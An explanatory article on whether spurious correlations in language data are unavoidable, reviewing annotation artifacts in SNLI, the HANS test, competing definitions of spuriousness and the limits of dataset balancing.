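# Are spurious correlations in language data unavoidable for language models?

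## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the end and repeating the process. It learns skills such as grammar and arithmetic through training, not from rules that programmers wrote. During training, an algorithm makes many small adjustments to the network's millions or billions of numerical weights so that its predictions better match the training data.

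Training of this kind rewards a right answer regardless of how the network reached it. Suppose most sentences in a dataset that contain the word "not" have the answer "contradiction". A network can then do well by looking for "not". The link between the word and the answer is a spurious correlation, which helps predict answers in that dataset but is not what makes them correct, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. Some researchers believe that nobody can remove all spurious correlations from language data, that language models will keep relying on them, and that a high test score is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons.

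### How researchers train and test language models

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages in training a chatbot, both of which change the network's weights. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, often trillions of words of websites, books and code. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers all later training. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is training on examples of the desired behaviour, and another round that uses people's rankings of alternative answers.

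Unlike fine-tuning, prompting does not change the network. The user describes a task in the input, perhaps with a few worked examples (in-context learning), and the same fixed network responds. When the debate over spurious correlations began, researchers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task, on thousands of inputs labeled with the output that counts as correct. They could then ask which features of the input, such as the presence of a word or the length of a sentence, the model had learned to use.

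Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark tests how well a model performs a particular type of task, normally by scoring its responses to a set of items with known answers. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that the tasks people care about are similar but not identical to the benchmark items, so the score is useful only if performance carries over to those tasks.

The traditional way to build such a test is to collect one pool of examples, train on most of it and test on the rest. This in-distribution test catches models that have only memorised their training examples, because they fail on new ones, but it does not protect against shortcuts. The input X and label Y have the same joint distribution in both sets, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), so any feature that predicts the label in the training set predicts it about equally well in the test set. Suppose a shortcut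 gives the same answer as the correct rule on 95% of the pool. A model that uses the shortcut will score about 95%, but a model that has learned the correct rule and makes a few mistakes could get the same score. The score alone does not show which rule a model has learned.

The difference shows only under distribution shift, when the examples come from a different source and the two rules disagree more often. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) is a survey that deals mostly with models of under a billion weights. It reports that the accuracy of BERT, a widely used model at the time, fell by more than 20% on language-understanding tasks when the test set no longer matched the training set.

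### Answers without the premise

Much of the early evidence comes from a single task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Researchers valued the task because it seemed to require many kinds of understanding.

The best-known dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has roughly 550,000 pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

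Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifier treats a sentence as little more than a bag of words and word pairs. It still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with text from more genres, it reached 53.9% on one test set and 52.3% on the other, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

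The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, workers negated something or said that the person in the caption was sleeping. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Entailed sentences tended to replace a specific word with a general one, and "animal" and "outdoors", which appeared in the guidelines, were among the strongest signs of entailment. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral. Researchers call such patterns, which come from the writing or labelling process, annotation artifacts.

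In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the experiment on ten datasets with a stronger neural network. A model that is given only part of each item is called a partial-input baseline, and its score estimates how well that part alone predicts the label. Their model scored 69.0% on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it also beat the best result then published for a model given both sentences.

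On the other four datasets, the model learned nothing and predicted the most common label. These datasets are the smallest in the collection, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer each, so they may contain artifacts that the model had too few examples to find.

To test what models do when they can read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this, but some easy pairs may be easy for good reasons (as they note, a dog really is an animal). The hypothesis-only classifier also got every hard pair wrong by definition, so the 72.7% must come from something other than the clues it used, whether the premise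 or subtler clues.

The finding has held up on SNLI, as one would expect of a dataset that has not changed. In December 2025 Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, once on full pairs and once on hypotheses only. It reached 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone; chance is 33.3%. He also measured how strongly particular phrases predict a label, using the share

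p(label | phrase) = count(phrase, label) / count(phrase).

The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in examples labeled contradiction, so a model can label those examples correctly without using the premise.

Román Jaimes argues, as Poliak and colleagues had, that the hypothesis-only score should replace chance as the baseline for this task. ELECTRA-Small scored 61.6% without the premise and 89.4% with it, so on that view the interesting part of the result is the 28-point difference. His experiment uses a small fine-tuned model, so it is evidence more about the dataset than about today's large prompted systems.

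### HANS: a test that separates the rule from the shortcut

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect clues in the premise or in how the two sentences match. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied such clues by guessing in advance three heuristics that a model might learn, each of which predicts "entailment" from the form of the sentences alone. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all occur in it. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, and under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

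All three heuristics often give the right answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". So McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which each heuristic gives the wrong answer half the time. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could otherwise have rejected "The book read the student" as odd.

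They then fine-tuned BERT, a model pretrained to fill in missing words, on MultiNLI. BERT was among the best models for this task at the time, and it scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. For each heuristic, the table gives one item on which it fails, along with BERT's accuracy on HANS. Guessing between "entailment" and "no entailment" would score 50% on HANS.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
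|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object (from "The senators mentioned the artist" to "The artist mentioned the senators"), BERT was never right. Three older types of network got at most 11% right in each of the three groups where the heuristics fail.

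The difficulty of the test sentences does not explain BERT's pattern of errors. The sentences are harder than most. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, scoring 75% where the hypothesis follows and 77% where it does not. Nearly all of BERT's errors were on sentences where the hypothesis does not follow, as the heuristics predict.

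McCoy and colleagues also found 2,158 pairs in the MultiNLI training data that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it and could therefore correct a model that used it. The heuristic is right on 89% of these pairs. The full training set has 392,702 pairs, so a test set of 10,000 pairs from the same source should contain about seven that contradict the heuristic. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is why the in-distribution score did not show that models relied on the heuristic.

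The same counts limit what HANS can show. The strict heuristic applies to only about 0.6% of the training pairs, far too few to account for a score of 84%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that high scores on standard tests may come from invalid heuristics. A looser tendency to answer "entailment" when the sentences share many words could account for more of the score, but HANS does not measure how much. It does show that BERT had not learned the intended rule in a form that worked on sentences its training data hardly covered.

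McCoy and colleagues also tested whether better data would help by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8% of its size. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. Since it could have learned either the right rule or just the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the training data and tested on those. BERT handled some of the unseen templates well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. This may be because the only passives in the added examples were cases of non-entailment, which would mean BERT had replaced one shortcut with another.

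These results describe models that researchers fine-tuned on a single dataset between 2018 and 2019, so the BERT figures do not measure how current systems perform.

### The argument in four steps

Findings like these led to a general argument about language models. Few people have defended all of it, and it is easier to assess one part at a time.

1. Language data always contain spurious correlations. Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, treated every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extended the point to combinations of words and called such correlations "inevitable" in large training sets.
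2. Models trained to predict come to rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues took their results, together with similar ones from other tasks, as strong evidence that models which learn from labelled examples will exploit whatever shortcuts the data offer.
3. Neither prompting, scale nor better data removes that reliance. Fodor comes closest to defending the whole of this step: he calls it infeasible to find and remove every statistical artifact, and he doubts that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, escape the problem.
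4. So benchmark scores are weak evidence of reasoning. This is Fodor's conclusion, and Melanie Mitchell had given a related warning in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), where she argued that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability.

A reader can accept the first step and reject the last. The first step is a claim about datasets. To draw a conclusion about a given model, one must add that the model uses the correlations, that no remedy stops it, and that they account for a large part of its score. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves do not accept every step. They think that balancing a dataset, by adding or removing examples until the telltale features no longer predict the label, cannot eliminate every spurious correlation without also destroying what a model should learn. Yet they recommend moving from large-scale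 fine-tuning to prompting with few or no examples, which would make little sense if prompting did nothing to reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

The last step also comes in different strengths. Millière and Buckner hold that performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further findings can overturn it, for instance when a model that passes a benchmark fails on trivial variations of it. Fodor goes much further, holding that benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of general ability at all. At the strongest end, Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that a related problem, harmful social bias, is inevitable given the design of any large language model as researchers now build them. If he is right, repairing datasets will not be enough, because the problem comes from the choice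 to learn from the statistics of text.

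## When does a correlation count as spurious?

Language data almost certainly always contain spurious correlations on one definition of "spurious", but on others it is an open question whether they do. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third thing that influences both. For example, the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon.

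Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that a spurious correlation can be stable and useful. For example, a model could predict the tides fairly well from moonlight. They also examined how 287 machine-learning papers explain what makes a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. More papers said that the correlation does not carry over to new data (44%), that the feature is irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it does harm (28%), or that a person would not use it (18%). A paper could give more than one of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer wants from the model.

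### Reasons, new data and single words

Schwartz and Stanovsky found three definitions of spurious correlation in language research. Under the one they label "ingenuine", a correlation is spurious if there is no apparent reason for it. The correlation between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI is a clear example. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) gives another from book reviews, where a classifier learned to treat "free" as a negative word because negative reviews often contained it. By contrast, one would expect "boring" to help determine whether a review is negative. But people disagree about whether a correlation has a reason. Negating a sentence is a real way to contradict it, so one could call the link between "not" and contradiction genuine.

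Under the "ungeneralizable" definition, a correlation is spurious if it works on particular examples but does not hold in general. Applying this definition doesn't require judging reasons, but it does require deciding which new data matter and how large a failure counts. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify the new data. Requiring a correlation to hold everywhere would make every correlation spurious, because one can always imagine data in which it fails.

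The "every-word" definition comes from *Competency Problems* and leaves less to judgement. Any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so a dataset is free of them only if every label is equally likely given any word:

p(label | feature) = 1 / (number of labels)

This is 1/2 when the labels are "positive" and "negative", and 1/3 for SNLI. Eisenstein (*Informativeness and Invariance*, 2022) notes that the argument also works if the feature and the label only have to be independent, which allows one label to be more common than another.

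*Competency Problems* uses the word "amazing" in film reviews as its main example. The word usually accompanies praise, but a competent speaker knows that it also appears in negated, sarcastic and metaphorical sentences and would not judge a review by that word alone. Its correlation with praise therefore reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way, and a model can exploit that correlation without understanding how words combine. Under the criterion, "amazing" can still matter in combination with other words.

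Anyone can check this criterion by counting, but it is very broad. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the strongest statistical evidence of a link to the "neutral" label. *Competency Problems* also acknowledges that using "amazing" as a cue helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. It is a problem only if the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

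Even *Competency Problems*, the paper that proposed the criterion, makes an exception to it. One of its analyses concerns whether a phrase belongs with the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or with the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase that begins with "of" almost never belongs with the verb. The paper does not count this correlation as an artifact, because grammar nearly determines the answer. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about why the correlation holds, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

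### What happens when the feature changes?

Under a causal definition, a feature's correlation with the label is spurious if changing the feature would not change the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that reads medical records and predicts a diagnosis. The records come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how staff write. The classifier learns to use formatting markers that reveal the hospital, and its accuracy falls on records from new hospitals. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause that links the writing style to the diagnosis. Moving a patient to a hospital with a different writing style would change the record but not the illness.

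Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a requirement on models. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the hospital, and let X(z) be the text that would exist if Z had the value z and everything else stayed fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

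Eisenstein applies the same test to the true label. He calls a correlation spurious if the feature predicts the label but changing only the feature would not change the label. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition for current training methods. It defines spurious features as patterns that correlate with correctness in the training set but do not causally determine it. For instance, if correct answers in the training data often contain a year, a model may learn to favour answers with years in them.

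Besides confounding, Veitch and colleagues describe selection, in which the choice of examples creates such a link. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then predict a high rating in this dataset, even if horror films in general are no better than others.

The causal definition can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe one patient's record as two hospitals would have written it. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical tests that any invariant model must pass, but a model can pass them without being invariant, and the right test depends on assumptions about how the data arose. Applying the definition also takes judgement. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which other customers find more helpful, so a positive tone can have a real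 link to helpfulness. Veitch and colleagues reserve the term "purely spurious" for cases without such a link. The association between a factor Z, such as tone, and the label is purely spurious if, given Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. In other cases, they call spuriousness "a problem-specific judgement" for the analyst.

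### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein built a toy grammar to show that the single-word and causal definitions can disagree in both directions. Each sentence has a topic, a verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious", and the task is to classify its sentiment as positive or negative. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. The grammar picks a topic and a sentiment together, and a number a between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the two go together:

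- pizza and positive: (1 + a)/4
- sushi and negative: (1 + a)/4
- pizza and negative: (1 − a)/4
- sushi and positive: (1 − a)/4

The two pizza lines add up to 1/2. If each topic always produces its own word, then

P(positive | pizza) = ((1 + a)/4) / (1/2) = (1 + a)/2.

With a = 0.4, 70% of the pizza sentences are positive and 30% of the sushi sentences are. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A model that uses only the topic would be right 70% of the time, and its accuracy would fall to 30% among reviewers with the opposite tastes (a = −0.4). Both definitions therefore count the correlation between topic and sentiment as spurious.

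They differ on the verb and the adjective. A positive sentence can be plain ("was delicious") or negated ("wasn't disappointing"), and so can a negative one ("was disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). The table shows how well "delicious" and "wasn't" predict the sentiment when writers negate at different rates.

| Positive sentences that are plain | Negative sentences that are plain | P(positive given "delicious") | P(positive given "wasn't") |
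|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, all four kinds of sentence are equally common. Neither word predicts the label by itself, so the data pass the single-word test. But the two words together determine the label, and swapping "was" for "wasn't" or "delicious" for "disappointing" still reverses the sentiment of every sentence.

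The single-word test therefore flags words that a model needs, and a word that passes may still be essential. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between a feature and the label is necessary for causal spuriousness but not sufficient. All the words in his grammar pass the single-word test only when a = 0 and writers negate exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. A larger grammar would have to meet more conditions of this kind, so real text will almost never pass, even if the people who write datasets have no biases. Under the causal definition, by contrast, the topic stops being a problem once a = 0, however often writers negate sentences.

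The causal definition is also meant to identify the correlations most likely to fail on new data. Eisenstein expects them to fail because the frequencies of words and topics change more easily between kinds of text than word meanings do. Veitch and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where only the non-causal association changes between training and use. Under further assumptions that depend on the causal structure, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model on the new data.

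The match is imperfect, however. "Delicious" goes from a strong clue in the first row of the table to a useless one in the last, just because writers negate more often. The word has the same meaning and affects the label in both rows. A model that relies on "delicious" alone would fail in the last row, which is the failure *Competency Problems* warns about.

### Words that a model needs but cannot rely on alone

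Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers call two different kinds of feature spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as Spielberg's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". Replacing the name leaves the sentiment unchanged, so a model should ignore it. Others are necessary for determining the label but not sufficient. If the premise says that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. A reader needs the word "not" to determine the label, but the word isn't enough on its own, because many hypotheses that contain it don't contradict their premises.

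They define the distinction with two probabilities, each averaged over the contexts in which the feature might appear:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example which has the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example which has neither would gain the label if one added the feature.

"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" (Joshi et al., 2022) defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Spuriousness is then a matter of degree, and the paper concedes that every feature in language may be at least slightly spurious, because context can nearly always change a word's effect. The probability of necessity shows whether a model should ignore a feature or learn how it combines with other words. A director's name has low necessity and low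 sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has low sufficiency but high necessity for contradiction, so a model should learn how it interacts with the rest of the sentence.

The distinction also affects how researchers test models. To check whether a model relies on directors' names, they can change the name and see whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't work for "not", because changing it often should change the prediction. Researchers instead have to keep the feature and vary the rest of the sentence, as HANS does with sentence pairs whose words overlap, but this can make the examples harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI right, but only 56.2% of those from HANS. The HANS pairs include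 constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, so some errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

When a feature has some real effect on the label, a model can use it too much or too little. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, discuss film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They propose that a feature's effect on the model's prediction should equal its true average effect on the label, which they write as

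E[Y | X, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X, do(T = 0)].

Here Y is the label, T records whether the feature is present, X is the rest of the text, and "do" means that someone sets T while leaving X alone. Full invariance is right only when this effect is zero. The effect is hard to estimate because the data contain the correlation. If a word almost never appears in a certain kind of text, the data offer little evidence of its effect there.

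### Three hard cases

The definitions give the same result for "cat" and for pizza, but different results for three cases that Schwartz and Stanovsky raise. The last case concerns the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" In 2022, when they wrote, the sensible answer without further context was Joe Biden. With "the year 2019" as context it was Donald Trump, and for the first season of the television series *The West Wing* it was Josiah Bartlet. The table applies each definition to the three cases.

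| A correlation is spurious if... | "Not" as a sign of contradiction | "Amazing" as a sign of praise | The current president as the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is no real reason for it | Disputed | No | No |
| it does not generalise | Yes, where writers negate for other purposes | Yes, where sarcasm or negation is common | Yes, for other years and for fiction |
| a single word predicts the label | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "president" favours one name |
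| changing the feature leaves the label unchanged | No | No | No |
| the feature is not sufficient for the label | Yes, though often necessary | Yes, to some degree | Yes, without the date or setting |

The correlation between "not" and contradiction is only partly spurious. Joshi and colleagues point out that it comes from both the word's meaning and crowd workers' habit of negating the premise to write a contradiction. The habit makes the correlation stronger than the meaning alone would. A model should learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning without learning how often crowd workers used it.

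The word "amazing" is a better test of the single-word definition, under which knowing that the word usually expresses praise counts as knowing a spurious correlation. That definition may be sensible for testing how well a model combines words, but it makes the claim that spurious correlations are unavoidable much less worrying.

Schwartz and Stanovsky think a model should learn the correlation in the president case. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, so a listener needs a default for when nobody mentions a year. They would still prefer a model to ask or decline to answer where it can. Their default from 2022 is now out of date, so a correlation can be right to learn and still fail later. The mistake would be to keep using the default when the context points to another answer.

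### Spurious for which task?

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, and the task is not always clear from the examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes prompts whose worked examples fit more than one task. In one prompt, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, which depends on its expected value. In the worked examples, every good bet happened to win and every bad bet lost, so judging the bets by outcome gives the same answers as judging them by expected value. Outcome is the spurious feature only because the prompt's writer meant the bets to be judged by expected value.

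The definitions above compare a feature with the label for a particular task, but in pretraining the only label is the next piece of text, and the best prediction gives each continuation an accurate probability. Suppose a model trains on text from Eisenstein's grammar with a = 0.4. After "The pizza", it should give a positive ending a probability of 0.7, because 70% of such sentences end that way. Using the link between pizza and praise is correct for predicting text, but the same link is spurious if someone later asks the model for the sentiment of the complete sentence "The pizza was disappointing".

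*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) uses a causal model to argue that language models learn associations in pretraining between the events in a problem and its answer, and carry them into later tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that, because language models learn to predict internet text, the probability of an answer will affect their accuracy even on tasks where it should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an effect in GPT-4. When decoding messages in a simple cipher, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely sequence of words. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better, but the result shows how a preference for likely text, which is correct in pretraining, can cause errors when the cipher alone determines the answer.

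## Must language data contain spurious correlations?

Researchers have offered three general arguments that spurious correlations are unavoidable. A list of flawed datasets can't establish this, because a more careful author might have avoided the flaws. *Competency Problems* starts from the habits of the people who write or choose examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky ask what would be left of a dataset if someone removed every correlation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, study logic puzzles generated by a program, where human habits play no part.

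### Why more data does not cure a biased sample

*Competency Problems* represents people's habits with a simple model. For example, someone builds a dataset by drawing film reviews one at a time from a source in which exactly half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. If a review contains "amazing" and is negative, they discard it with probability r and draw again. They keep all other reviews.

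Suppose 200 reviews with the word come up. All 100 positive ones stay, along with about 100(1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those that stay is

p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

When r = 0, the share is 1/2, and it rises to 1 as r rises to 1. The number of reviews cancels out, so the share depends only on r.

Nobody builds datasets exactly this way, but the model is meant as a first approximation to the result of many habits, such as copying words from the instructions or using "amazing" more often in praise than in sarcasm.

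In a real dataset, the observed share also varies by chance. If the word occurs n times, the share has an average of 1/(2 − r) and a variance of (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). (The paper prints the variance with an extra square, which doesn't affect the argument.) With r = 0.1, the average is 0.526. After 100 occurrences the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the observed share could easily be 0.5 or less. After 10,000 occurrences it is about 0.005, and the share will almost certainly be above 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it, because the observed share gets closer to 0.526, not to 0.5.

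This leads to a statistical test. If there were no bias, the share would have an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The test therefore flags a word when its share exceeds

1/2 + z/(2√n),

where z sets how strict the test is. A dataset has thousands of words, and some will look biased by luck. For SNLI, *Competency Problems* divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which gives z ≈ 4.96. Setting 1/(2 − r) equal to the threshold and solving for n gives n = (z(2 − r)/r)². At that number of occurrences, the test has about an even chance of catching the bias.

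| Share of negative examples rejected (r) | Resulting share of positive examples | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 970,000 |

SNLI has three labels, so the test compares each label's share of a word's occurrences with 1/3. It flagged a very large number of words, many more than earlier searches that ranked words by how strongly they predict a label. Some were extreme cases, such as "nobody". Others were common words that lean slightly towards entailment, such as "there" and "near". For a word that occurs 10,000 times, a label needs a share of only about 35.7% for the word to be flagged.

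The test flagged many fewer words in a random 24% sample of SNLI than in the full dataset. *Competency Problems* cites this as evidence that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. But the same people, with the same habits, wrote the examples in both. A larger dataset just lets the test detect more of the correlations.

The derivation also assumes that the bias runs in one direction. If people reject positive examples of the word with probability q as well, the share becomes (1 − q)/(2 − r − q), which is 1/2 whenever q = r. Writers' opposite biases can therefore cancel out, and *Competency Problems* says that adding more writers should help. More writers would not remove habits that they all share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions. The paper calls some bias "inevitable for some features in practice", but the derivation assumes this bias and shows only what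 follows from it.

### A conclusion that is hard to avoid

The argument may not need its premise about human bias. Eisenstein objects that *Competency Problems* overstates the role of biased annotators. As his toy grammar showed, the single-word definition requires a balance that even unbiased writers would almost never produce.

*Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) made a more general version of this point sixteen years before *Competency Problems*. People choose words for a purpose, so two features of language are almost never exactly independent, and a statistical test will reject independence once there is enough data. Kilgarriff compares this to supermarket purchases. Buying cat food has no obvious connection to buying shoe polish, but if richer people or Saturday shoppers buy slightly more of both, a billion shopping trips will probably show a statistically significant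 link.

He demonstrated the problem with 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. He randomly split them into two equal collections and compared how often each word occurred in the two. If words behaved like independent random draws, his measure of the difference would average 0.5. Instead, it averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group. The test found "significant" differences for very many words, even though the texts had been split at random, because words in a text don't occur independently of one another.

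The SNLI test has a similar weakness. It treats each occurrence of a word as an independent draw, although a single worker may have written many sentences with the same habits. The evidence for some flagged words may therefore be weaker than the test suggests. Koplenig (2019) goes further and argues that corpus linguists should abandon such tests, because collections of natural text don't meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language from a sample. Even so, the correlations in SNLI can be counted directly, and a model trained on the data can learn from them whatever their cause.

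Another argument for the same conclusion relies only on the size of the data. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* proves that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations somewhere, even if their contents are random. It doesn't prove that a particular word will predict a label, and for any fixed word, a correlation due only to chance tends to shrink as the data grow.

Kilgarriff's reasoning also applies to the causal definition of spuriousness. Reviewers are unlikely to praise pizza and sushi at exactly the same rate, so the topic of a review will nearly always predict its sentiment a little. But the correlation may be tiny. With r = 0.1, a classifier that labeled every review containing "amazing" as positive would be right on 52.6% of those reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. Any large dataset almost certainly contains some spurious correlation, but it is much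 less certain that the correlations are strong enough, alone or together, to produce a high score.

### The balancing dilemma

If single words predict the label, one could add or remove examples until they no longer do. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this moves the problem to combinations of words. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Training phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
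| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could fit these examples by learning what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it had memorised "very good" as positive, it would get new phrases like "not very good" wrong, and it could only guess at "good" by itself. Removing this shortcut requires balancing pairs of words as well. The same reasoning then applies to longer expressions, such as "worst day ever".

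The trouble is that combinations of words also carry the meaning that a model should learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. In the original four examples neither digit predicts the output by itself, but the pair determines it. The added examples balance the pairs too:

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
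|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

Every pair of digits now appears once with each label, so the pairs alone give no information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that a model could not learn the function from this data. That is too strong if the model can see the star, because the balancing has only moved the information from pairs to triples. One rule still fits all eight rows: the label is the XOR of the digits, reversed if there is a star.

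Their general argument avoids this problem by assuming that nobody adds longer examples at the end. Let n be the length of the longest document in a dataset. If someone balances every combination of up to n features, then even a complete document doesn't help predict its label, and a model has nothing left to learn from the dataset. In practice no one could balance a dataset this fully with correct labels, since the same review would have to be labeled positive half the time and negative the other half.

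Balancing too little leaves shortcuts, and balancing everything destroys the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky say they don't know whether some level in between removes all spurious correlations and keeps enough to learn from, or whether an algorithm could find it. Such a level does exist for the original XOR examples, where single digits predict nothing and the pair determines the answer, so a model that relies on the pair will never be wrong. Natural language is harder because a longer context can nearly always reverse a phrase's meaning. "Very good" means something else after "not", and "not very good" means something else in a sarcastic review. If a phrase is spurious whenever some context could reverse its meaning, then phrases of any length can be spurious.

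The dilemma is much weaker when the goal is to remove only features that have no effect on the label. For example, balancing pizza and sushi in Eisenstein's grammar loses nothing worth learning. Doing this for real text requires knowing which features are irrelevant, and Eisenstein thinks that takes knowledge of the task, not just the correlations. But it doesn't require balancing every combination of words.

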